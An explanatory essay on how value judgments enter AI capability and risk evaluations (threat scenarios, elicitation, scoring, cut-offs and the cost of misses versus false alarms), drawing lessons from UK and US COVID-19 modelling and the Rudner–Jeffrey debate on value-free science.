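# Value judgments in AI capability and risk evaluations, and what pandemic modelling teaches about them

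## Where value judgments enter an evaluation

An AI capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests, many of them before a new model's release. Some, called dangerous-capability evaluations, test for skills that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking important computer systems. The results matter because leading AI companies have adopted policies under which certain findings require stronger safeguards or a halt.

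People make many choices in producing an evaluation's score, and some of those choices depend on what they care about as well as on what they know. This is easy to miss because a finished evaluation looks like a measurement, with a score and perhaps a margin of error. Epidemiologists faced the same kind of choice when they modelled COVID-19, and philosophers of science have since examined those models in detail, using terms that fit AI evaluations well enough to borrow.

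### System cards, scorecards and dashboards

The public mostly learns about evaluation results from three products. One is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sorts some of the tests by whether they bear on a "High" or a "Critical" level. These documents are long. The card for two Anthropic models is 319 pages, according to the blog review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

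A scorecard is a table or chart that sorts models, risks or companies into grades or levels. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) contains one for grading system cards. A reviewer gives a card 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each of 28 criteria for how fully it reports its chemical and biological tests.

A capability dashboard is a regularly updated public page of scores, rankings or trend lines for AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and 78 model reports. Each report opens with a few percentages, such as the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against requests for help with chemical weapons.

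### Value judgments, representational decisions and mixed claims

A value judgment is a choice that evidence alone cannot settle, because it depends on what matters and how much. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, imagines a pedestrian who asks an expert whether there is time to cross the road before a truck arrives. The expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive. To answer yes or no, the expert also has to judge how bad a collision would be compared with the good of getting across, which knowledge about trucks cannot determine.

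A representational decision is a choice of what a model or test includes and how it stands for the real thing. An underground railway map leaves out the streets and straightens the bends in the track, which suits a passenger changing trains but misleads a visitor on foot. Harvard and Winsberg (2022) argue in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* that such decisions are adequate or inadequate for a purpose rather than true or false, and people's purposes reflect their values.

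*Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues, 2021) identifies decisions of this kind throughout a Canadian model that compared taking the AstraZeneca vaccine at once with waiting. The modellers included age, sex and front-line work, but left out income and race. They also had two official estimates of the risk from a rare clotting disorder that the vaccine could cause. The European regulator put the chance of developing it at 1 in 153,000, with a 21% chance of death, while Canada's advisory committee put it at 1 in 100,000, with a 40% chance of death. These estimates imply about 1.4 and 4 deaths per million people vaccinated, respectively. The modellers ran their calculation with both.

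A mixed claim sounds factual but contains a value-laden term. Alexandrova proposed the name in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, and one of her examples is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can test that with surveys, but first they have to decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well as a person. The vaccine modellers also made a mixed claim when they concluded that the benefits of continuing to vaccinate front-line workers far outweighed the risk. Someone has to decide what counts as a benefit, and Harvard and colleagues point out that it could be quality of life or deaths averted.

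### One test from start to finish

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, divide the evaluation of an existing model into four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand for that harm, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger some action if it can. Scoring, a summary and usually a chart come on top. Imagine a developer that takes a new model through all of this to learn whether it could help amateurs make a biological weapon. (The scores below are invented.)

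The evaluation begins with a threat scenario, an account of who could cause which harm with the model, and by what steps. The developer borrows a sample scenario from McCaslin and colleagues, in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 is held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill. It could have chosen a well-funded team of trained biologists instead. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account of current practice, developers usually build scenarios from historical data and expert analysis. Both help, but a developer with the budget for one scenario can't determine from these alone whether to worry more about many weak groups or a few strong ones.

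The developer then chooses the tasks, and writes 100 short-answer questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. These questions are a proxy for building a weapon, and Barnett and Thiergart note that a poor score is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A more direct test would put novices in a laboratory, half with the model and half with a search engine, and measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the stated alternative. That would take far more time and money. Studies can show how well the questions predict laboratory success, but the developer also has to choose how much accuracy to give up for speed, and does so by using questions instead of the laboratory test.

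Then the developer has to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. With plain prompts, the model scores 52%. A week spent improving the prompts raises the score to 58%, and a version of the model trained not to refuse requests reaches 64%. Another month of work might raise it further. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, which depends on the developer's threat scenario. It also suggests leaving a margin for techniques that outsiders discover after release. The size of that margin depends on how much the developer minds underestimating what the model can do.

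Scoring requires a judgment when the model answers the same question differently on different tries. Suppose it makes five attempts at each question and gets one question right twice. An average gives 0.4 for that question, a majority rule gives 0, and a rule that counts any success gives 1. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, warns evaluators that this choice changes what they are measuring. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The developer's 64% is an average. Someone worried about an attacker who would try all five answers would want the rule that counts any success.

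Interpreting the model's 64% requires a cut-off. The sample by McCaslin and colleagues uses 60%, the score of human novices on the test. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill, and a score of 60% or more calls for further testing. Developers also use the performance of human experts as a cut-off. If experts score 75% on the imaginary test, the model scores above the novices but below the experts. Both baselines can be measured by testing people, but deciding which one should cause alarm is a value judgment. So is setting the capability thresholds in developers' real policies, which are the levels of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

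The developer has run three other tests, and the model stayed under the cut-off on each. Its report needs one summary level for biological risk. The level is "moderate" if the worst result decides it and "low" if all four results count together. Real system cards contain such summaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, roughly a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, as "low". That description combines an estimate of the risk with a judgment about how much risk of catastrophe can be called low.

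Last, someone draws a chart. The developer's previous model scored 56%, eight points below the new one. The new model's bar is one seventh taller than the old one's if the axis starts at zero, and more than twice as tall if it starts at 50%. Both charts are accurate, so the designer has to decide whether readers should notice the difference.

### Misses, false alarms and the cut-off

A score from 100 questions is also imprecise. The margin of error around 64% is about nine points either way, so the model's underlying ability could be above or below the 60% line. The developer may therefore call a dangerous model safe (a miss) or a safe model dangerous (a false alarm). Moving the line to make one error less likely makes the other more likely, just as a stricter hiring filter lets through fewer people who cannot do the job but turns away more strong candidates.

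Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Its seriousness depends on the harm each error does. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this makes value judgments part of a scientist's work, and Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need only supply probabilities. Simple arithmetic can turn the harms of the two errors into a cut-off for accepting a claim.

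Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, each counted against what the right decision would have cost. A developer that does nothing faces an expected cost of p × M. A developer that acts, say by delaying the release, faces an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is worthwhile when the first figure is larger:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

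Suppose the evaluators put the probability of danger at 5%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so the developer should act. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 4.95F, where F is the loss from a false alarm, and acting has one of 0.95F. If a miss is only 9 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 0.45F and acting still has one of 0.95F, so the developer should go ahead with the release. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and on the 5% but still disagree about the release. This happens when one puts the ratio above 19, where the cut-off is exactly 5%, and the other puts it below.

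The formula is a simplification, partly because it assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If the safeguards would prevent only half of it, the cut-off rises from 1% to about 2%. The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what action follows. If another round of testing would do a tenth as much harm as a delayed release, and would catch the danger, the cut-off for more testing falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A probability of 0.5% would then justify more tests but not a delay. The Frontier Model Forum reasons similarly when it says that developers may send too many models for closer study, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running additional tests. That is a judgment about M and F, and a fairly easy one, since extra testing does about the least harm of any response to a false alarm. Judgments about safeguards are harder. With Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose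 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its restrictions) while it worked on how often its filters flag harmless requests.

### Errors, bias and harmless choices

Many errors in evaluations have nothing to do with values. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark, from "max effort" to "high effort". People can accept these corrections even if they disagree about how bad it would be for an evaluation to miss a risk.

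Bias is harder to tell apart from a value judgment, because both can push a result in one direction. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms from several disciplines, lists skewed datasets, misaligned incentives and the gaming of results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) blames the structure of the field, in which the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and gain from their use. An incentive does not prove that any particular result is slanted. A developer that sets its cut-off at 75% before the test, because it thinks false alarms do serious damage, has made a value judgment that others can dispute. If it instead raises the cut-off from 60% to 75% after seeing a score of 64%, it has chosen the standard to get the result it wanted, which is bias. Readers cannot tell from the final number which of these happened, so McCaslin and colleagues have good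 reason to ask developers whether they set their score ranges before or after running the test.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes benchmarks as "normative artefacts" that encode trade-offs between values such as accuracy and fairness. A benchmark can do this even if not all of its many small technical settings matter. Evaluators can find out which ones do with a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under other reasonable choices to see how far the result moves. Harvard and Winsberg observe that modellers can sometimes change an input a great deal without affecting the results. If the imaginary developer shuffles the order of its questions and the score goes from 64% to 63.8%, no conclusion changes and nobody needs to argue about the order. If the score had been 60.1%, the same 0.2-point drop would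 have taken it below the threshold.

How far to vary an input is a choice. The Canadian vaccine modellers tried two estimates of the clotting disorder's rate. Harvard and colleagues note that the modellers could have raised the rate tenfold, and a reader who especially feared the disorder would have had reason to want that.

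## How scenarios and thresholds shaped COVID-19 policy

In January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread in Britain, so the government's advisers planned around a reasonable worst case, which is a bad but plausible scenario, not a forecast. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of experts that the government convenes in a crisis, had explained the method to Parliament in 2010. Planners leave out disasters so unlikely that preparing for them would waste resources. They then prepare for the worst of those that remain and expect to cope with anything milder. Deciding which disasters to leave out is a value judgment, because it depends on how much money and effort people would spend to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

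### The first British plan

In *Science and policy in extremis*, the philosopher Birch (2021) reconstructed the plan from SAGE's minutes and draft papers. SAGE's worst case, adapted from one for pandemic influenza, assumed that 80% of the population would catch the virus within about nine weeks and 1% of those infected would die, causing about 520,000 excess deaths in three months. A draft of 4 March also assumed that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive in time.

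Other assumptions were optimistic. SAGE assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nobody took precautions, and that the epidemic would double every four to six days. *The Lancet* had already published an estimate of 2.7 infections per person, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had estimated between 4.7 and 6.6. The advisers also expected surveillance to detect an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak. Later modelling, which Birch cites, estimates that total infections in England rose from 20,000 to 28,000 by 2 March to between 1.9 and 2.3 million by 23 March, which means they doubled about every three days.

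SAGE was pessimistic about what the government could do. It assumed a single round of restrictions lasting 13 to 17 weeks. It considered 50% compliance with household quarantine high, and thought contact tracing would be useless once the virus was spreading freely.

The advisers' sketch of the consequences appears in a draft paper of 9 March. One line shows the epidemic under a "high" reduction in transmission. It passes through the population by the summer, flattened but not stopped, and leaves enough people immune to prevent a second wave. The other shows the epidemic under a "very high" reduction that the government later lifts. Few people catch the virus in spring, so few are immune in autumn, and a disastrous second peak follows.

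SAGE's expectation of a second peak did not allow for a vaccine, effective contact tracing, people keeping their distance for longer, or restrictions returning when cases rose. With any of these, stopping the virus in spring would do more than postpone the deaths. Between 5 and 16 March, SAGE supported isolating people with symptoms and their households, and shielding the vulnerable a couple of weeks later. It did not recommend closing schools or general social distancing, and the 9 March draft called a subset of the available measures "ideal".

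Birch concludes that SAGE's major mistake was relying too heavily on this one set of worst-case assumptions. He rejects the common complaint that the advisers were not cautious enough, since fear of the autumn peak was guiding them. The problem was the assumption that a plan for the worst case would also work in milder ones. This is true of hospital beds, because a ward built for a thousand patients can treat five hundred, but not when the milder case calls for a different strategy. A government that is sure no vaccine will come may accept a large wave in spring, and will regret it if a vaccine arrives in December, as one did.

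A defender of the sketch can point out that Britain did have a terrible second wave, with the official death toll rising from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021. Birch replies that even this wave left the country far short of herd immunity, since another followed in the summer of 2021 despite mass vaccination. An epidemic left to run its course without a vaccine would have been much larger.

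The documents are good evidence of what SAGE advised, but weaker evidence of why ministers waited. The minutes of the main emergency committee are classified, and Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told Parliament that the real decisions were often made in informal meetings. The worst case may also have been only part of the reason that modellers neglected stricter measures. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report of the public UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes evidence from John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. He said that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". If so, ministers saw no detailed results for some options because modellers had guessed that ministers would refuse them.

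### The Imperial College paper

On 16 March SAGE discussed a paper by Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London. It compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which pushes infections down and holds them there. One graph showed how many critical care beds would be needed under several policies, with a line for the number available. Even with mitigation, projected demand rose to at least eight times supply. The paper concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

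Birch points out that a model cannot by itself establish which strategy is viable. The paper's suppression strategy required schools to be closed about two thirds of the time for at least 18 months, and the graph of hospital beds does not show the harm to children. Ferguson and colleagues did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy. To call suppression the only viable one, they had to judge that an overwhelmed health service would be worse than those closures. Most people may well agree with this value judgment, but a reader could easily mistake it for a result of the model.

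SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, agreed the same day that the government should adopt the strategy as soon as practical. The government advised people to avoid social contact. On 18 March, SAGE recommended closing schools, and they closed on 20 March. The national lockdown began on 23 March.

Birch thinks the paper is more likely to have influenced the government by presenting a new option than through the graph. He can find no sign in SAGE's papers from before 16 March that anyone treated long, repeated school closures as a realistic possibility. He doubts that the graph changed the government's mind, because SAGE had written on 26 February that demand for beds would probably overtake supply well before the peak. He allows that some members may not have grasped the size of the gap. On 12 March Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had shown the public a slide that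 showed no gap.

Events in Downing Street also count against the simple story. According to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, a new strategy was taking shape there over the weekend of 14 and 15 March. A version of the article in the Saudi Gazette describes a whiteboard graph labelled "100,000+ people dying in corridors". It also includes a message that Cummings sent to Boris Johnson, the prime minister, on 15 March, saying that Vallance supported a "Plan B" to prevent the collapse of the health service. The Imperial paper is dated 16 March. Ferguson's work could still have influenced the strategy, since the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023) records that he had emailed an earlier paper to a Downing Street adviser on 10 March.

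At the same time, modellers were revising their estimate of how fast the epidemic was doubling. *Making pandemics big* (Rhodes and Lancaster, 2022), which draws on interviews with 29 modellers and other scientists about the response, reports that modellers had assumed a doubling time of five to seven days, but data from several European countries now suggested three. They also expected restrictions to take about nine days to show any effect. In nine days, an epidemic that doubles every six days grows to 2.8 times its size, while one that doubles every three days grows to eight times. At the faster rate, doubling the number of hospital beds, even if it were possible, would delay the point at which hospitals filled up by only three days.

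Rhodes and Lancaster treat the new estimate as one of several influences, including the advisory committees, time pressure and a mood of alarm. They conducted their interviews more than a year later and did not set out to establish what caused the decision. Overall, there is strong evidence that modelling helped to bring about the lockdown, but only weak evidence that this particular graph did.

### The slide with 4,000 deaths a day

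On 31 October 2020 Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. At the same briefing, Vallance and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, presented a slide of winter projections from several modelling groups. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, passed 4,000 deaths a day. The seven-day average in the spring had peaked at a little over 900.

The curve was a scenario, an estimate of how many people might die if the government took no further action. A forecast predicts what will happen, such as how many cases there will be next week. Nobody can check a scenario that assumes no lockdown once a lockdown begins, but this one had already been running for several weeks, so its early part could be checked. According to *Covid*, a BBC report from the following week, the scenario had put deaths at 1,000 a day by the end of October, while the actual average was about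 a quarter of that. Whoever chose the slide therefore had good reason to replace the curve or add a warning, regardless of how cautious they thought a government should be.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the official regulator of statistics, commented mostly on how the government had presented the figures. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, it welcomed the publication of the slides' sources but pointed out that this came three days after the slides. Ed Humpherson, the regulator's director general, wrote to Vallance on 5 November about *Transparency of data related to COVID-19* (Humpherson, 2020). The regulator warned that late publication had "the potential to confuse the public" (quoted in HuffPost's *UK Stats Watchdog Criticises Government For Hiding Covid Data*). Vallance expressed regret if the handling of the data had caused concern, as Osborne (2020) reported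 in *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'*.

City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that the government also corrected an error in two slides, cutting the upper ends of their ranges for deaths and hospital admissions by a third. The new upper figure for deaths was 1,010 a day by 8 December, so the old one must have been about 1,500. These were shorter-range projections, and the correction did not change the 4,000 curve. Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, asked ministers whether they were choosing figures to suit the policy.

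Johnson was already announcing the lockdown when the slide was shown, so the slide cannot have persuaded ministers to order it, although they may have seen the same curves in private. Infections had been rising for weeks, and on 21 September SAGE had given the government a shortlist of stricter measures. The government adopted only the advice to work from home. Hallett describes the scenarios as part of the public justification for the decision. The evidence that they affected the policy is therefore weak. There is better evidence that they harmed the modellers, whom newspapers and politicians attacked when deaths did not reach the "predicted" level.

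The government's own reasonable worst case for that winter understated the threat, whereas the October slide overstated it. Officials and modellers drew up the scenario in the summer, and it stayed confidential until *The Spectator* obtained it on 29 October. It assumed that infections would double by the end of August and again in the first half of September, and that unspecified measures would then hold them steady until the end of October. Birch finds it remarkable that a worst case should assume the government would act effectively and on time. SPI-M-O described the scenario as "agreed with ministers", and Birch argues that politicians may tell modellers which measures they are willing to take, but should not decide how well those measures will work. The September measures did not stop the rise, so a planner relying on the July scenario would have prepared for too little.

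### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021 a new variant, Omicron, was spreading through England faster than any before it. On 18 December SPI-M-O published scenarios for a winter with no restrictions beyond those already in force. In these scenarios, daily hospital admissions in England peaked at 3,000 to 10,000 and daily deaths at 600 to 6,000.

The scenarios behind a wide range like this can all share an assumption, even though the range seems to cover the possibilities. The team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, whose work fed into the discussion, varied how easily Omicron evaded immunity and how well boosters worked, but assumed that Omicron made people as ill as Delta, the variant before it. Early reports from South Africa suggested a milder illness. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan adjusted the School's model to match, and found that COVID patients would fill about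 a third as many beds as at the peak of January 2021.

Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, on Twitter why the published scenarios had left out the possibility that Omicron would be mild. Medley answered that the group generally modelled what policy officials asked for, and that officials were interested in situations where they would have to make a decision. In his view, a mild scenario would not inform a decision because the government would not need to act.

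Leaving out mild scenarios makes sense for a hospital manager who needs to know how many beds to prepare. It makes much less sense for a minister considering new restrictions, because leaving things as they are is also a decision. The minister needs to know how likely the restrictions are to be unnecessary, and a set of scenarios without the mild ones hides that possibility.

Medley described the work informally, on social media, but other evidence fits what he said. Vallance had told a parliamentary committee in November 2020 that the modellers worked on what a government secretariat saw as a reasonable worst case. Hallett also describes ministers and officials asking SPI-M-O for so many specific scenarios that the group could not keep up.

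The UK's four governments responded differently to the scenarios. England's ministers met on 20 December and added no restrictions, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened theirs after Christmas. In England, daily admissions peaked a little above 2,000 and daily deaths at under 300, below both published ranges. Nelson's question was therefore a good one, but the outcome does not show that the severe scenarios were unreasonable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* reports that more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, and concludes that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. A government that ignored the severe scenarios and avoided disaster may have judged the odds well or been lucky.

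### The American map that changed colour overnight

Changing a threshold can have as much effect as changing a scenario. On 25 February 2022, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced the formula it used to map risk by county. The old formula set each county's level by whichever was worse, its new cases over a week or its share of positive tests. A county was "high" with at least 100 cases per 100,000 people or at least 10% of tests positive, and "substantial" with 50 to 99 cases or 8% to 9.9%. At both levels, the CDC advised everyone to wear a mask in indoor public places.

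The new formula relied mostly on hospital data. It used weekly COVID admissions per 100,000 people and the share of staffed hospital beds that COVID patients occupied, and again the worse result counted. Case numbers only determined which set of cut-offs applied.

| New level | Fewer than 200 weekly cases per 100,000 | 200 or more weekly cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10 admissions and under 10% of beds | Not available |
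| Medium | 10 to 19.9 admissions, or 10% to 14.9% of beds | Under 10 admissions and under 10% of beds |
| High | 20 or more admissions, or 15% or more of beds | 10 or more admissions, or 10% or more of beds |

The CDC now advised masks for everyone only at the high level. A county with 150 weekly cases per 100,000 people, 6 admissions and 4% of its beds in use for COVID would have been rated high under the old formula, the top of four levels, and its residents advised to wear masks. With the same figures, it was rated low under the new formula, so the CDC no longer gave them that advice.

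More than 95% of US counties had been rated substantial or high. Under the new formula, about 37% of counties, with about 28% of the population, were rated high, and the rest were rated low or medium.

The CDC made the change because vaccination and earlier infections had given most people some protection, so a given number of cases led to fewer severe illnesses than before. The agency also checked how well its new indicators predicted pressure on intensive care and deaths three weeks later. This check is evidence that the indicators measure strain on hospitals, but it can't show that a risk map should measure that strain. Someone with a weak immune system might care much more about the chance of meeting an infected person in a shop, which the old map tracked better. The CDC kept publishing the old levels for hospitals and nursing homes, so it evidently thought both maps were useful.

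This threshold shaped federal advice directly, since the advice was part of the formula. The effect of the change on behaviour is harder to know, because New Jersey, Connecticut, Delaware and other states had announced more than two weeks earlier that they would end mask requirements. The new map may have encouraged places that were still undecided to do the same.

### What the UK Inquiry found

The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, recommended that the British governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios (summarised in a briefing by NHS Providers, 2024). Its second report, published on 20 November 2025, covered political decisions during the pandemic and recommended planning for multiple scenarios, with the short and long term considered together (quoted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

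Birch thinks that the worst-case scenario pushed the advisers towards the wrong strategy, whereas Hallett thinks that ministers did too little about the danger it described. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, she says that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population could catch the virus, with great loss of life, and still failed to act with urgency. She calls February 2020 "a lost month". Both criticisms can be true, because a scenario can be alarming and still leave people unsure what to do, particularly when it assumes that the strongest measures will fail.

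She also found that ministers repeatedly mistook scenarios for forecasts. Whitty told the Inquiry that the advisers had not presented the scenarios as predictions. Vallance's notes from the time describe Johnson struggling with graphs, relative risk and doubling times. The Inquiry wants governments to prepare a short training course in modelling for decision-makers. That would help with the confusion, but ministers still wouldn't know which scenarios were missing.

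The report particularly criticises the lack of economic modelling. SAGE did not consider economic effects, and there was no equivalent panel of economists. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser at the time, told the Inquiry that the department could estimate the effects of some individual measures, such as the effect of school closures on parents' ability to work. It had no estimate of how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. She said that the virus and people's reactions to it were too uncertain for reliable predictions.

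In September 2020 the Treasury advised the chancellor to "push back strongly" against a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, and described the likely economic effects as "catastrophic" and "severe". The Treasury's paper did not analyse the economic harm if infections continued to rise, so it gave only one side of the comparison. In October, Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis". The epidemic models had estimated the deaths that restrictions might prevent, but not the effect of restrictions on people's livelihoods. In the terms of the cut-off formula, ministers had no usable figure for the cost of a false alarm, which the Treasury might have supplied.

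Sources disagree about how much better the Treasury could have done. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the department says that it combined a standard epidemic model with an economic one in the summer of 2020 to study voluntary distancing, and that the results depended on the assumptions. The Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* questions why the Treasury did not use combined models to make policy. Lombardelli considered a single model of health and the economy unworkable, but Hallett heard evidence that one was possible and wants the government to try. Even rough results would have shown ministers which assumptions mattered most, though they would still have had to decide how much lost income or schooling to accept for each death prevented.

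Hallett also found that the four governments did not examine the social effects of lockdown closely enough, especially on vulnerable people and on children out of school. Secrecy made the imbalance worse, because SAGE's minutes and papers were public from May 2020 while the economic advice was not. Anyone following the published record could believe that ministers were listening only to scientists. Ministers encouraged this belief by insisting that they were "following the science", a phrase that Hallett thinks obscured their own responsibility.

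### The 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known finding, which comes from a model, is that deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 would have been 48% lower, or about 23,000 fewer, if the lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier. The Inquiry states this with varying confidence. In her statement, Hallett says that "the evidence suggests" it. The full report, in a sentence that the World Socialist Web Site (2025) quotes, says that modelling "has established" the number.

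Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, researchers who have long criticised the official response, object to the stronger wording. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), a GB News article, reports their view that the Inquiry has presented speculative modelling as settled historical fact. It adds that the figure came from Ferguson's team at Imperial. Heneghan and Jefferson had already complained on the day the Inquiry's report was published, in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2025), that it often took its premises at face value. Both sides had taken part in the policy debate in 2020. Ferguson's team argued for suppression in March, and Heneghan was among the scientists Johnson consulted in September for a dissenting view.

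The objection to the word "established" is sound, because nobody can observe what would have happened if lockdown had begun on 16 March. A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on assumptions. Suppose that deaths after a lockdown are proportional to the number of people infected when it starts. If infections were doubling every three days, they would have grown fivefold in a week, and a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 80% of the deaths. If they were doubling every seven days, it would have prevented 50%, which is close to the Inquiry's figure. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the voluntary measures of 16 March and people's own fear had already slowed the virus. It also depends on whether people would have obeyed a lockdown as strictly a week earlier, when fewer had died.

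None of this makes 23,000 a bad estimate, and the case for acting sooner does not depend on the exact number, because a week's delay while infections are growing leads to more deaths under any of these assumptions. Hallett also thinks earlier voluntary restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, so locking down a week sooner was not the only alternative.

The estimate also depends on its end date, 1 July 2020, which falls before the second wave. The advisers who drew the sketch of 9 March worried that people who escaped infection in spring would catch the virus in autumn. Some of the 23,000 might have died in the second wave, and others would have lived to receive a vaccine. A count that ran to spring 2021 would include both groups, but would need a further assumption about what the government did in between.

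## The view that evaluators should report facts and leave values to others

In 2020 British ministers said they were following the science, while their scientific advisers said that ministers made the decisions. Both statements assume that what experts find can be separated from what a government chooses to do about it. Philosophers use the term "value-free ideal" for the rule that scientists should keep to the findings. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, discusses a version in which scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic value judgments (moral, political and social ones) "as much as possible" when they make genuinely scientific choices.

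An AI evaluator who followed the rule would report that a model scored 64% and human novices 60%, give the margin of error, and stop. A minister, a regulator or a company's board would then decide whether to be alarmed.

### The case from accountability

Two evaluators who agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous can still give opposite verdicts if they disagree about how much worse missing a dangerous model is than raising a false alarm. A minister who sees only the two verdicts will think the evaluators disagree about the model. If the minister sees only one verdict, the evaluator has already weighed the harms, and the minister can't weigh them differently without the 5% figure.

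Birch explains why this matters in a democracy. Voters can demand that a minister explain a decision, and can remove the minister if they dislike the reasons. They have no such power over advisers, whose values may differ from theirs. If the advisers make a single recommendation and the minister accepts it, the only reason the minister can give is that the advisers seemed trustworthy. Birch calls this an accountability gap, because nobody answers to the public for the value judgment behind the decision.

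The closing of British schools may be an example. It involved a trade-off between children's education and the strain on hospitals. In *Following the Science*, the philosophers Bradley and Roussos find no evidence that the government's emergency committee told SAGE how to weigh the two. Either nobody weighed them, which they consider a failure of responsibility, or the scientists did, which they consider undemocratic. They also object that the government never made clear what monetary value it placed on reducing a person's risk of death, a number that heavily affects any cost-benefit comparison of lockdowns.

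### Whether a scientist can avoid accepting anything

The accountability argument is only useful if experts can do their work without making value judgments. Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953; "qua" means "in the role of") is the classic argument that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

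He set aside an easier argument, that scientists use their values to choose what to study. Defenders of value-free science could readily answer that this choice comes before the science begins. Accepting a hypothesis is harder to dismiss this way because it is part of the scientific method.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children must be much surer that it is clean than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, so no single verdict suits both. If scientists always used the strictest standard, the vet would have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports only a probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply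 their own standard.

AI models have even more varied users than vaccines do. A school, a bank and a weapons laboratory could read the same test result and reasonably make different decisions about the model.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he still counted Rudner's argument among the weightiest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account did not much resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them. He wrote that such difficulties might defeat his own theory but could not save Rudner's.

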